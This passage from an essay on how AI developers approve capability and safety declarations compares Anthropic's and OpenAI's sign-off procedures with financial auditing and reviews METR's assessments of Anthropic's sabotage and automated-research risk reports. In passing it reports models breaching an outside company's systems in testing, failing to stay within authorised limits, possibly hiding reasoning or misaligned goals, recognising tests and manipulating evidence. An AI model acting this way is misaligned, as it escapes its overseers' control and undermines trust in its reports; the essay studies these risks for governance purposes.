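A developer could still apply the rule to its own reports. Model M's developer has shown its prompts and network layout to a government institute, so it could make a qualified claim about that network and include any reservations from the institute's statement. If it had not shown them to anyone, it could report the 60 failures but not cite them as a reason to release Model M without the stronger safeguards.

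## Who signs inside the company

In Model M's record, one of five evaluators objected to the word "cannot". The executive read the objection and signed anyway. If one executive can decide alone, an objection matters only if it persuades that person. Anthropic and OpenAI involve more people, but at both companies, managers who also run the business normally make the final decision.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has the company's own experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the development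 or release plans that depend on it can go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors.

The board and the Trust therefore usually learn of a decision after the executives have made it. They must approve the report only if "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models already pose it, plays a major role in the case for going ahead. Extra signatures make sense here, since a company could use its rivals' recklessness to excuse almost anything. But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the argument plays a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy where it is unclear, so one of the two people whose power a board vote would limit may decide whether the vote happens.

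The policy also doesn't require the colleagues who criticise a draft to be separate from the people who wrote it.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends which safeguards a model needs. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. In 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee's members also sat on the full board, which made the committee's independence unclear, according to *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, a copy of a report by The Verge.

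Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee, which leaves it unclear whether every decision receives that review and oversight.

Google DeepMind gives the decision to company councils. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, since revised, staff draw up a response plan when a model approaches a capability threshold, and the councils review and approve the plan. A council can bring in more kinds of expertise than two executives, but holding one person responsible for its decisions is harder.

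### What a Risk Report covers

Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026, and must publish one every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which describes one model at its release, a Risk Report covers every model the public can use, plus any internal model whose risks significantly exceed those in the previous report. For each threat, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and state whether it believes it has crossed the relevant threshold. It must also explain why the benefits justify the overall risk, and review whether its decisions to start using internal models between reports still seem reasonable.

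The full approval procedure applies to the Risk Report, not to each release. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, came out in September, the month after Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. For other releases, the only approval the policy clearly requires is the Responsible Scaling Officer's. A system card's statement that a model lacks a dangerous capability could therefore depend on one person's signature.

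Anthropic revised the policy four times in the five months after version 3.0:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research and how Anthropic uses internal feedback on Risk Reports |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers, and required regular briefings for it |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Reworded the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and changed when an analysis between reports is due |
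| 3.4 | 8 July | Narrowed the AI research threshold, let a report describe the position up to 30 days before publication, and required Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions |

Version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees who must receive the unredacted report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. The rest must receive a lightly redacted version. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to circulate throughout a fast-growing company. The change still leaves many people who could object, provided some of them understand the tests.

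The August report includes Claude's own review of the part on misaligned models. Claude might catch errors that tired colleagues miss. But Anthropic warns in its own policy that once AI does much of the research behind risk assessments, AI systems might manipulate the evidence. Claude's review is therefore a useful addition to human criticism but a poor substitute for it.

### Fixed tests or an argument

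The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in 2023, relied on tests fixed in advance. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company also promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed tests with an "affirmative case", an argument that a model is sufficiently far from a capability threshold.

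If Model M's developer had decided in advance that reaching the second server would trigger stronger safeguards, Model M's best attempt would have triggered them without debate. With an affirmative case, the developer would have to argue that Model M is far from being able to steal the records. A good reviewer could object that the testers used only one network, a flaw that a fixed test would never reveal. But the developer could also argue that the second server was unusually easy to reach and shouldn't count.

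Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change. The first was that fixed tests can miss new risks or trigger safeguards well below the level that is dangerous. The second was that its most accurate tests changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve them in advance.

Anthropic also had problems in its first year under the old rules, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of tests three days late, using the extra time to improve elicitation. It replaced some of the specified autonomy tasks with ones it considered better, which arguably broke the rules. Some tests left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. In one area, the tests weren't designed to show the safety buffer the policy required, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal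 risk, and that evaluation science could not yet support such a precise buffer. The new version dropped the buffer and a rule about how much computation to spend on elicitation.

Critics reply that a developer can shape an argument to suit itself more easily than a test. By 2026, Anthropic's standard for industry-wide safety was a "strong argument" that a developer has contained the risks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, observed that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so the design depends on trust. In a companion post, Mowshowitz argued that the company had already damaged that trust by abandoning promises people had relied on.

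Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment. In February 2026, it declared that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out took judgements "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

The lapses of 2024 support the critics too. Anyone with the records can check whether a test was three days late or whether testers sampled several answers. It is much harder to show that a company accepted an argument that was too weak. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve the arguments, also propose changes to the policy, though the board has to approve those changes after consulting the Trust.

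Events in November 2026 show that judgement can also lead a company to admit a risk earlier. One way to meet Anthropic's AI research threshold is for AI to help double the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A fixed test of Mythos 5.2 might well have let Anthropic wait. But the company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors can sue over a serious omission, so it had reasons to be candid that it wouldn't have in an ordinary system card.

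A developer can use both methods. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. It then considers further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, before making a "holistic judgment". This works well if the company can freely use its judgement to add safeguards but can't use it to remove them without disclosing it. If a model reaches the preset score and the company still declares it below the threshold, the company should publish its reasons.

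### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in its November post that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

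The decision shows that OpenAI can refuse to sign off on a model even when it has a launch planned. But this refusal was easier to justify than many, because the model had misbehaved in testing. An executive who doubts a declaration that a model lacks a dangerous capability often has no such evidence, and can object only that the testers may not have searched well enough.

The delay also seems to have been short. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, according to a headline listed beside *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) on Techkoll, a Swedish news site that uses AI to write its stories. If that is right, OpenAI had a newer model out within about seven weeks of the reported decision. A problem that took a year to fix would be a harder test of the approval process.

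### Signing before release

A signature at release comes too late to prevent harm from a model used inside the company. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Developers also rely heavily on unreleased models in their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. Employees using the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The estimates are informal, but they suggest that the model was already doing consequential work.

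OpenAI responded by moving some of its checks earlier. In August, it paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened safeguards, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported, and restarted the run later that month. In September, it argued that developers should have to produce a safety case before a frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. By November, it had introduced its own safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and from there to release.

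Nobody can test a model before it is trained, so an inability argument at that stage is a forecast based on earlier models and checkpoints, and it may be wrong. The safety case therefore has to show that the company could contain a model more capable than it expects. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. If those models fail, that is some evidence that the containment works, but the model in training may be better at escaping than the models that tested it.

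A developer can make up for some of this uncertainty by signing in stages. Model M's developer could allow training to start based on the model's containment, test the model at set checkpoints, and require a new signature if it reached the second server. This requires repeated testing and leaves expensive computers idle while people decide.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models and moved the early training of the next one from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using newly trained models to research future ones. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts an earlier complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's approach, that the framework Anthropic wrote to comply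 with the law contains no binding rules on internal use. The waiting period addresses part of that complaint, but Anthropic set the rule itself and can change it.

### Resisting commercial pressure

Anthropic's pause came 11 days after its initial public offering. The offering raised more than $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Amodei described the delays as costly, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares rose on the news. One rise in the share price is weak evidence that investors will reward caution, especially if a rival releases a better model during the next delay.

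Naming the person who decides makes it harder for people to blame someone else. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is Sam McCandlish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He is also a co-founder, so he has the standing to stop a release but probably also a large stake in the company's success. Anthropic bars people with a financial interest in the company from serving as outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, but sets no such condition for the two people who approve them. OpenAI's framework refers only to "Leadership". SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness after a period without a permanent one.

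Recording dissent protects the decision better. Anthropic's executives must pass the internal feedback on a Risk Report to the board and the Trust, so they can't present a disputed report as unanimous. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish that feedback, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers were satisfied. OpenAI must record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. If one of those conditions occurs, anyone with access to the document can ask why the model is still available.

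Employees need a way to object when the normal procedure fails. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all such reports. Anthropic promises to protect the people who make them from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. These channels suit an employee who has seen someone break a rule, but an evaluator who thinks the argument for a declaration is weak may have no breach to report, because the policy leaves that judgement to the two executives.

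People also need time to interpret the results. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic told investors it had not always recognised large accelerations in its own progress promptly, and might miss them again. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to as much as six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than well. But its policy sets no minimum time between the last test and the decision. The new 14-day wait before internal research use is a better approach, since nobody has to argue for a delay as a launch date nears. A similar wait before release would give evaluators time to write down their objections and the board time to read them before the executives sign.

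## How finance makes people answer for a signature

Since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its chief executive has had to certify its accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after frauds such as WorldCom's. He could go to prison for certifying a report he knows is false. An outside auditor must also answer for the accounts, and a regulator inspects the auditor's work. The chief executive also approves the company's Risk Reports, but he does so under a policy that the company wrote and can change.

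### What executives swear to

Section 302 of the Act, now part of *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no important falsehood or misleading omission and fairly presents the company's finances.

An executive who certifies a report only "based on their knowledge" could benefit from avoiding bad news. Section 302 therefore also makes the two officers responsible for internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate. They certify that they designed these controls so that important information reaches them, and that they evaluated the controls within the 90 days before the report. They must also have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about any serious weakness in the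 controls and any fraud, however small, by managers or employees with a significant role in the controls.

Section 906, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, adds criminal penalties. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the officer does so wilfully, the limits rise to $5 million and 20 years. Under Section 304, if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts, the officers must repay any bonuses and share-sale profits from the 12 months after the faulty report came out, even if the misconduct was not their own.

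Under a similar rule, Model M's executive would certify that the evaluation record left out nothing important and that worrying results reliably reached the executive. If the testers left out ready-made hacking scripts and the executive never heard about it, not knowing would be a poor excuse, because the executive's job would include arranging to be told.

### Checking the controls

Section 404 adds a yearly check on the controls themselves. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess them. According to Crowe's *SOX Section 404 Compliance*, managers usually work out where serious errors could arise, design controls to prevent them, test the controls and report the results. At larger companies, section 404(b) also requires the outside auditor to audit the controls and publish a separate opinion. The equivalent in capability testing would be an audit of the whole testing process, including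 whether the logs capture every attempt and whether testers always receive the version the company plans to release.

Evidence on the benefits of these audits is mixed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked at 100 companies that had corrected their accounts in 2022 and 2023. Of the 56 that were exempt from section 404(b), 73% reported both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses in them, compared with 59% of the 44 that were not exempt. The audits may improve controls, but exempt companies are mostly smaller or newer, which could also explain the gap. GAO cautions that its sample does not represent companies in general. Because every company in the sample had made corrections, it also can't be used to tell whether the audits prevent errors.

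The costs are easier to see. Rehmann's *Understanding Internal Control Audits and Their Impact on Smaller Public Companies* describes testimony to Congress that a drug developer with no revenue when the rule first applied to it in 2021 had since spent about $11 million complying, roughly the price of a large mid-stage clinical trial. Another witness, Lawrence Cunningham of the University of Delaware, warned that companies can misreport their finances despite strong controls, or report them accurately despite weak ones. Allen (2025) testified that section 404(b) may also reduce innovation at young firms.

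In May 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, proposed to exempt many more companies from Section 404(b). The rule would apply only to companies that have at least $2 billion of publicly held shares and have been reporting to the SEC for five years. According to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*, the SEC estimates that 81% of companies would be exempt, though they account for only 6.5% of the value of publicly held shares. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objected that the proposal would turn a temporary concession for new companies into the permanent norm for most. A&O Shearman expects final rules in early 2027 (*The SEC's Public Company Agenda*, 2026). If the SEC adopts the five-year condition as proposed, Anthropic will not need an auditor's opinion on its financial controls until late 2031.

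### Two strengths of assurance

Auditors use different wording depending on how much work they have done. A full audit gives reasonable assurance, meaning high confidence but not certainty, and the auditor states an opinion that the accounts present the company's finances fairly. A review of quarterly figures gives limited assurance. The auditor mainly asks questions and compares figures, then states that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts need significant changes.

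The difference also affects what counts as bad work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Sarbanes-Oxley created, sets standards for auditors of listed companies. Under its standard *AS 1220*, an audit is seriously deficient if the team failed to obtain enough appropriate evidence, and a quarterly review is deficient if the team failed to carry out the necessary procedures. An auditor therefore needs evidence that the accounts are right, while a reviewer only has to complete suitable checks without finding that the accounts are wrong.

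Suppose an outside firm receives Model M's record of 60 failures. To give reasonable assurance on the executive's declaration, the firm would have to write, "In our opinion, Model M cannot carry out a complete intrusion into a small company's network without expert help." The evidence can't support that sentence, because the testers used only one network and did not fine-tune the model. The firm would have to refuse to sign, ask for more tests, or give an opinion on a narrower claim, such as "In our opinion, the developer ran 60 attempts as described, and Model M stole the records in none of them."

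To give limited assurance, the firm might read the record, question the testers and write, "Nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe that Model M can carry out such an intrusion." The same 60 failures now seem to support a much broader claim, since nobody at the firm saw a theft. A firm that did less work would find this statement even easier to sign, so it is of little use without a list of what the firm did. Here, a careful firm should not sign it without reservations, because the missing scripts and the evaluator's objection did come to its attention.

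### A file that a stranger can follow

Auditors must also keep a record that someone else can check. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the file must allow "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand what the team did, what it found and what it concluded. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. An experienced auditor is one who understands auditing and has studied the company's industry.

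The audit file must include important information that contradicts the final conclusion. If team members disagreed about a significant matter, the file must also record the disagreement and why they settled it as they did. Anyone who still disagrees should add that to the file. If someone later finds a gap in the file, the auditor can't fill it with a spoken explanation alone.

The firm must close the file within 14 days of releasing its report, a limit the PCAOB cut from 45 days (Federal Register, 2024). It then keeps the file for seven years and may not delete anything. It can add material, but each addition must show the date, who prepared it and the reason.

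Model M's record would meet only part of this standard. It includes the objection to the word "cannot" but not the executive's reasons for overruling it. It also shows that the testers read all 60 transcripts, but not who read which ones, so an outsider wouldn't know whom to ask about a doubtful attempt.

### The second partner

AS 1220 requires a second person to approve an audit firm's opinion before the firm lets the client use it. This reviewer is usually another partner in the firm and must know enough to have led the audit. The reviewer examines the team's most important judgements, including how it responded to the risk of fraud, but can't make decisions for the team. Anyone who led either of the client's previous two audits is normally ineligible, since they might defend their own earlier work.

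The reviewer may approve the opinion only if, after a careful review, he or she is "not aware of a significant engagement deficiency". The approval is a negative finding too, and it could be worth little if the reviewer only skimmed the file. Still, the reviewer can block the opinion by withholding approval, a power Anthropic's internal critics don't have over a Risk Report.

### Wirecard and the bank nobody asked

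Even several layers of approval can fail if everyone relies on the same false evidence. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash probably did not exist. EY, one of the four largest audit firms, had approved its accounts for years.

Wirecard claimed to hold much of the money through a trustee at a bank in Singapore. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that EY did not ask the bank directly for three years whether the money was there. It relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. EY blamed an elaborate fraud involving several parties, but auditors confirm balances directly with banks partly because a client might forge its documents.

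The team went wrong in gathering evidence, before anyone weighed it. A second partner could have read a tidy file of screenshots and agreed with the team's conclusion. The experienced-auditor test might have exposed the problem, because a file that recorded each document's source would have shown that none came straight from the bank, but only if somebody had read it sceptically.

Reviewers of AI models are in a similar position when they work only from a developer's transcripts or, as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, rely partly on assurances they haven't verified. A reviewer of Model M could rerun a random sample of the attempts on their own computers, using a copy of the release version. They could also compare the developer's computing bills with the number of recorded attempts, which might reveal unreported tests.

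### What inspectors find

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and others at least every three years. Inspectors read the files of selected audits and report the most serious deficiencies, where the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence. The accounts may still be correct, just as a model may lack a dangerous capability even if its testers barely looked for it.

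These failures have been common. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports that the four largest firms had a combined failure rate of 26% in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two largest firms inspected, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits of brokerage firms they examined in 2025. Inspectors mostly choose the riskier audits of listed companies, so the figures for the large firms probably overstate the failure rate across all their audits.

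The fall to 8% could mean that the largest firms improved or that inspectors became more lenient. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, examines both explanations in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). He calculates that the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%, and that random variation would produce a drop as large as the one from 20% to 8% about once in 14,000 times. EY's rate fell furthest, from 37% in 2023 to 5% in 2025.

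Kramer suspects that the regulator has become more lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Firms can challenge a draft report before the public sees it, first with the board and then with the SEC. The four firms' reports had all carried the same date a year earlier but were now dated up to nine weeks apart, and Kramer thinks such challenges might explain the gap. He concedes that his case is speculative, because the process is confidential. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, the audit profession's own association, attributes the lower rates to firms' progress in fixing earlier problems.

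Outsiders can't tell who is right from the rates alone, since few findings could mean either a careless inspector or an excellent audit firm. Doctors solved this problem with back-to-back colonoscopies, in which the second examination showed how many growths the first had missed. An inspector of AI evaluations could have a second team reinspect some files without seeing the first team's conclusions, and publish how often the second team found something new.

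Enforcement also weakened. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reported that the PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and that penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million. An inspector for AI would be exposed to the same kind of political change if one government department could replace its leaders and cut its budget.

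The PCAOB also gives firms a reason to correct faults in their overall quality control, by keeping its criticisms of those faults private unless a firm fails to deal with them within 12 months. It published previously withheld parts of two reports for this reason on 1 September 2026 (PCAOB, 2026). A similar delay might suit criticisms of a developer's testing process, provided the developer did not rely on the flawed tests to release a model in the meantime.

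### Effective challenge inside banks

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose in a crisis. American regulators' 2011 guidance on the risks of these models, SR 11-7, called for "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026 but kept that principle. Effective challenge means that experts criticise a model throughout its life and get the bank to change it where necessary. They need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing and influence to bring about change.

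The evaluator who objected to Model M's declaration had the expertise but lacked influence. The developer could fix this with a rule that any written objection halts the release until the executive either orders another test or sends the board written reasons for going ahead.

Under the new guidance, banks normally validate a model before first using it. If they urgently need to use it sooner, they should consider limits on its use or closer monitoring. They should also look for assumptions or data that several models share, because one error could then affect them all. That advice also applies to AI developers that declare a new model safe by comparing it with an earlier one.

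The guidance is not binding and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. It covers models such as credit-scoring formulas but excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider novel and rapidly evolving. They plan to request information about both, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

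A credit-scoring formula is also easier to challenge than a declaration that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability. The bank can compare the formula's predictions with the number of borrowers who later default, so it will find out within a few years if the formula performs badly. AI developers seldom get such feedback on their declarations.

### Where the comparison fails

An auditor can state that accounts are fair because detailed accounting rules define what a company may count as revenue or must record as debt. Two auditors may argue over a difficult case, but they apply the same rules. AI evaluators have no agreed rules on how many attempts to make, which tools to supply or when to stop.

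Auditors can also check many facts with someone outside the company. The Singapore bank could have told EY whether it held Wirecard's money. Nobody outside Model M's developer has a record of what Model M can do, so a reviewer has to find out by testing it.

The other difficulty is that a listed company pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid upsetting it. Sarbanes-Oxley reduces this conflict by barring auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. It also funds the PCAOB, which inspects audit firms, through a fee on public companies and broker-dealers, so audit firms can't punish a harsh inspection by withholding payment. The fee was $306 million after a recent cut, according to Canadian Accountant. AI developers could likewise pay into a common fund that appoints reviewers, but each developer would still control how much access to its model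 a reviewer received.

### What developers could adopt now

Practices that concern facts about the testing can start now, but those that require judging whether the testing was sufficient need agreed standards first.

| Practice | Ready now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An executive certifies that the record is complete and that bad news reaches the top | Yes | The executive can find out whether both are true |
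| The developer closes the file soon after release and keeps contrary evidence and dissent | Yes | It only has to preserve records it already has |
| A reviewer with no part in the tests can block the release | Yes | The developer can grant this power in its own policy |
| An outside firm gives limited assurance and lists its procedures | Yes | Readers can judge the procedures for themselves |
| Inspectors check whether the developer followed its own test plan | Yes | The plan supplies the standard |
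| An outside firm gives reasonable assurance that a capability is absent | No | Reviewers first need to agree on minimum elicitation and controls |
| Inspectors publish comparable deficiency rates | No | They need a common definition of sufficient evidence |
| The law punishes executives for careless conclusions | No | Courts need a standard of competent testing to judge them by |

Penalties for lying don't require such standards. If Model M had stolen the records once and the executive certified that it never had, disagreement about proper elicitation would not excuse the false statement. An executive who honestly reported all 60 failures and then wrote that the model "cannot" steal the records would be much harder to punish, because the profession has not yet agreed on how much evidence that word requires.

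## How outsiders review a sign-off

If an audit firm approves false accounts, a regulator can inspect its files and punish it. Outsiders who review an AI developer's declarations mostly work under private agreements with the developer, which chooses them and decides what they may see. These reviewers can do three jobs.

| Job | What the outsider does | What a favourable result would mean for Model M |
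|---|---|---|
| Running tests | Tries to draw out the capability independently | A second team also failed to make Model M steal the records |
| Reviewing the argument | Reads the developer's evidence, including confidential material, and judges whether it supports the conclusion | The 60 failures and the other evidence justify the declaration |
| Auditing the procedure | Checks whether the developer did what its policy promised | The developer filed its test plan on time and the right person signed |

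A developer can do well on one of these reviews and badly on another. Model M's developer filed its plan before testing, and the executive read the objection before signing. An audit of the procedure might therefore find nothing wrong, but a reviewer of the argument would still object to the word "cannot".

About once a year, Anthropic must commission a third party to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, but not whether its decisions were right. METR spent ten business days testing Claude Opus 5.5. It has also reviewed Anthropic's arguments three times, and those are the most detailed public reviews of this kind.

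### METR's first two reviews

Anthropic wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) as practice for obligations it might later have under its own policy. The report concluded that the company's models at the time posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own, against their developers' intentions, in ways that would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Much of the case was an inability argument. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks and couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while working on them.

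METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low. METR had read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability.

One answer on that list turned out to be doubtful. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentations. It had done only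 one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

METR also disputed some of the evidence that Opus 4 was incapable of serious sabotage. Anthropic had not reported results with very expensive scaffolding, such as taking a vote among 1,000 attempts, and METR thought Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with such scaffolding. METR still accepted the conclusion, because even that would fall far short of what serious sabotage requires.

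Anthropic fixed many of the problems METR raised, and the number of significant ones fell from six in an earlier draft of the review to three in the published version. This improved the report but made it harder for outsiders to see how good Anthropic's argument had been before METR's feedback. METR therefore published two versions of its next review, one on the report it first received and one on Anthropic's revision, and advised people to read the first.

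METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), finished in March, covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it had two main objections: Opus 4.6 might have recognised Anthropic's tests of its behaviour as artificial, and Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from those tests. It said it would have been less confident in the low-risk conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

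Anthropic's confidential answers both reassured METR and gave it new doubts. Anthropic told METR that its scan of training environments for incentives to seek power had failed on 4% of them. Staff had then checked that those environments looked no worse than the rest, which reassured METR. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in an experiment on covert sabotage. The flaws meant that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at sabotage than reported, but they also led METR to expect undiscovered flaws in other experiments.

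### A survey of 16 employees

METR's third review, published in May 2026, is the most relevant to declarations of absence. It covers the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that deals with models automating research and development. The worry is that AI could do the work of whole research teams and greatly speed up progress in dangerous fields. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines an argument with four steps:

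1. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, and automation there would give early warning of automation elsewhere.
2. Opus 4.6 can't easily replace even an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
3. It is therefore not close to fully automating research in AI or any other key field.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is therefore very low.

Opus 4.6 already scored at or near the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer establish the second step. The company instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools.

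Eleven of the 16 participants initially chose "unlikely". Of the other five, three thought it likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The Risk Report then stated that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

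In its March review, METR accepted that all five had changed their answers. During the May review, Anthropic told METR that one of them had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026), the summary of METR's original review, calls this a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one had not directly answered. METR left the issue out of an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

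The correction changes only one answer out of 16, but METR found other faults in the survey. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". People who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 49% would have ticked the same box, so even 16 such answers couldn't show that the chance was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

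The follow-up could also have biased the result. Anthropic went back only to people whose answers suggested higher risk, so anyone who had misread the question in the other direction had no chance to reconsider. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had received only summaries of the conversations. The survey's wording could have biased answers in the same direction, because the crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that employees could judge the question well. In its own earlier trials, people had been poor at estimating how AI affects their work, and some of these employees may have spent little time with the new model.

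Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. Opus 4.6 might greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it, for example by running and analysing all the experiments while people chose the direction. METR thought the first step was probably right, but Anthropic had given no explicit argument that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in other fields, such as weapons research. METR lacked the expertise in weapons and hacking to check this itself.

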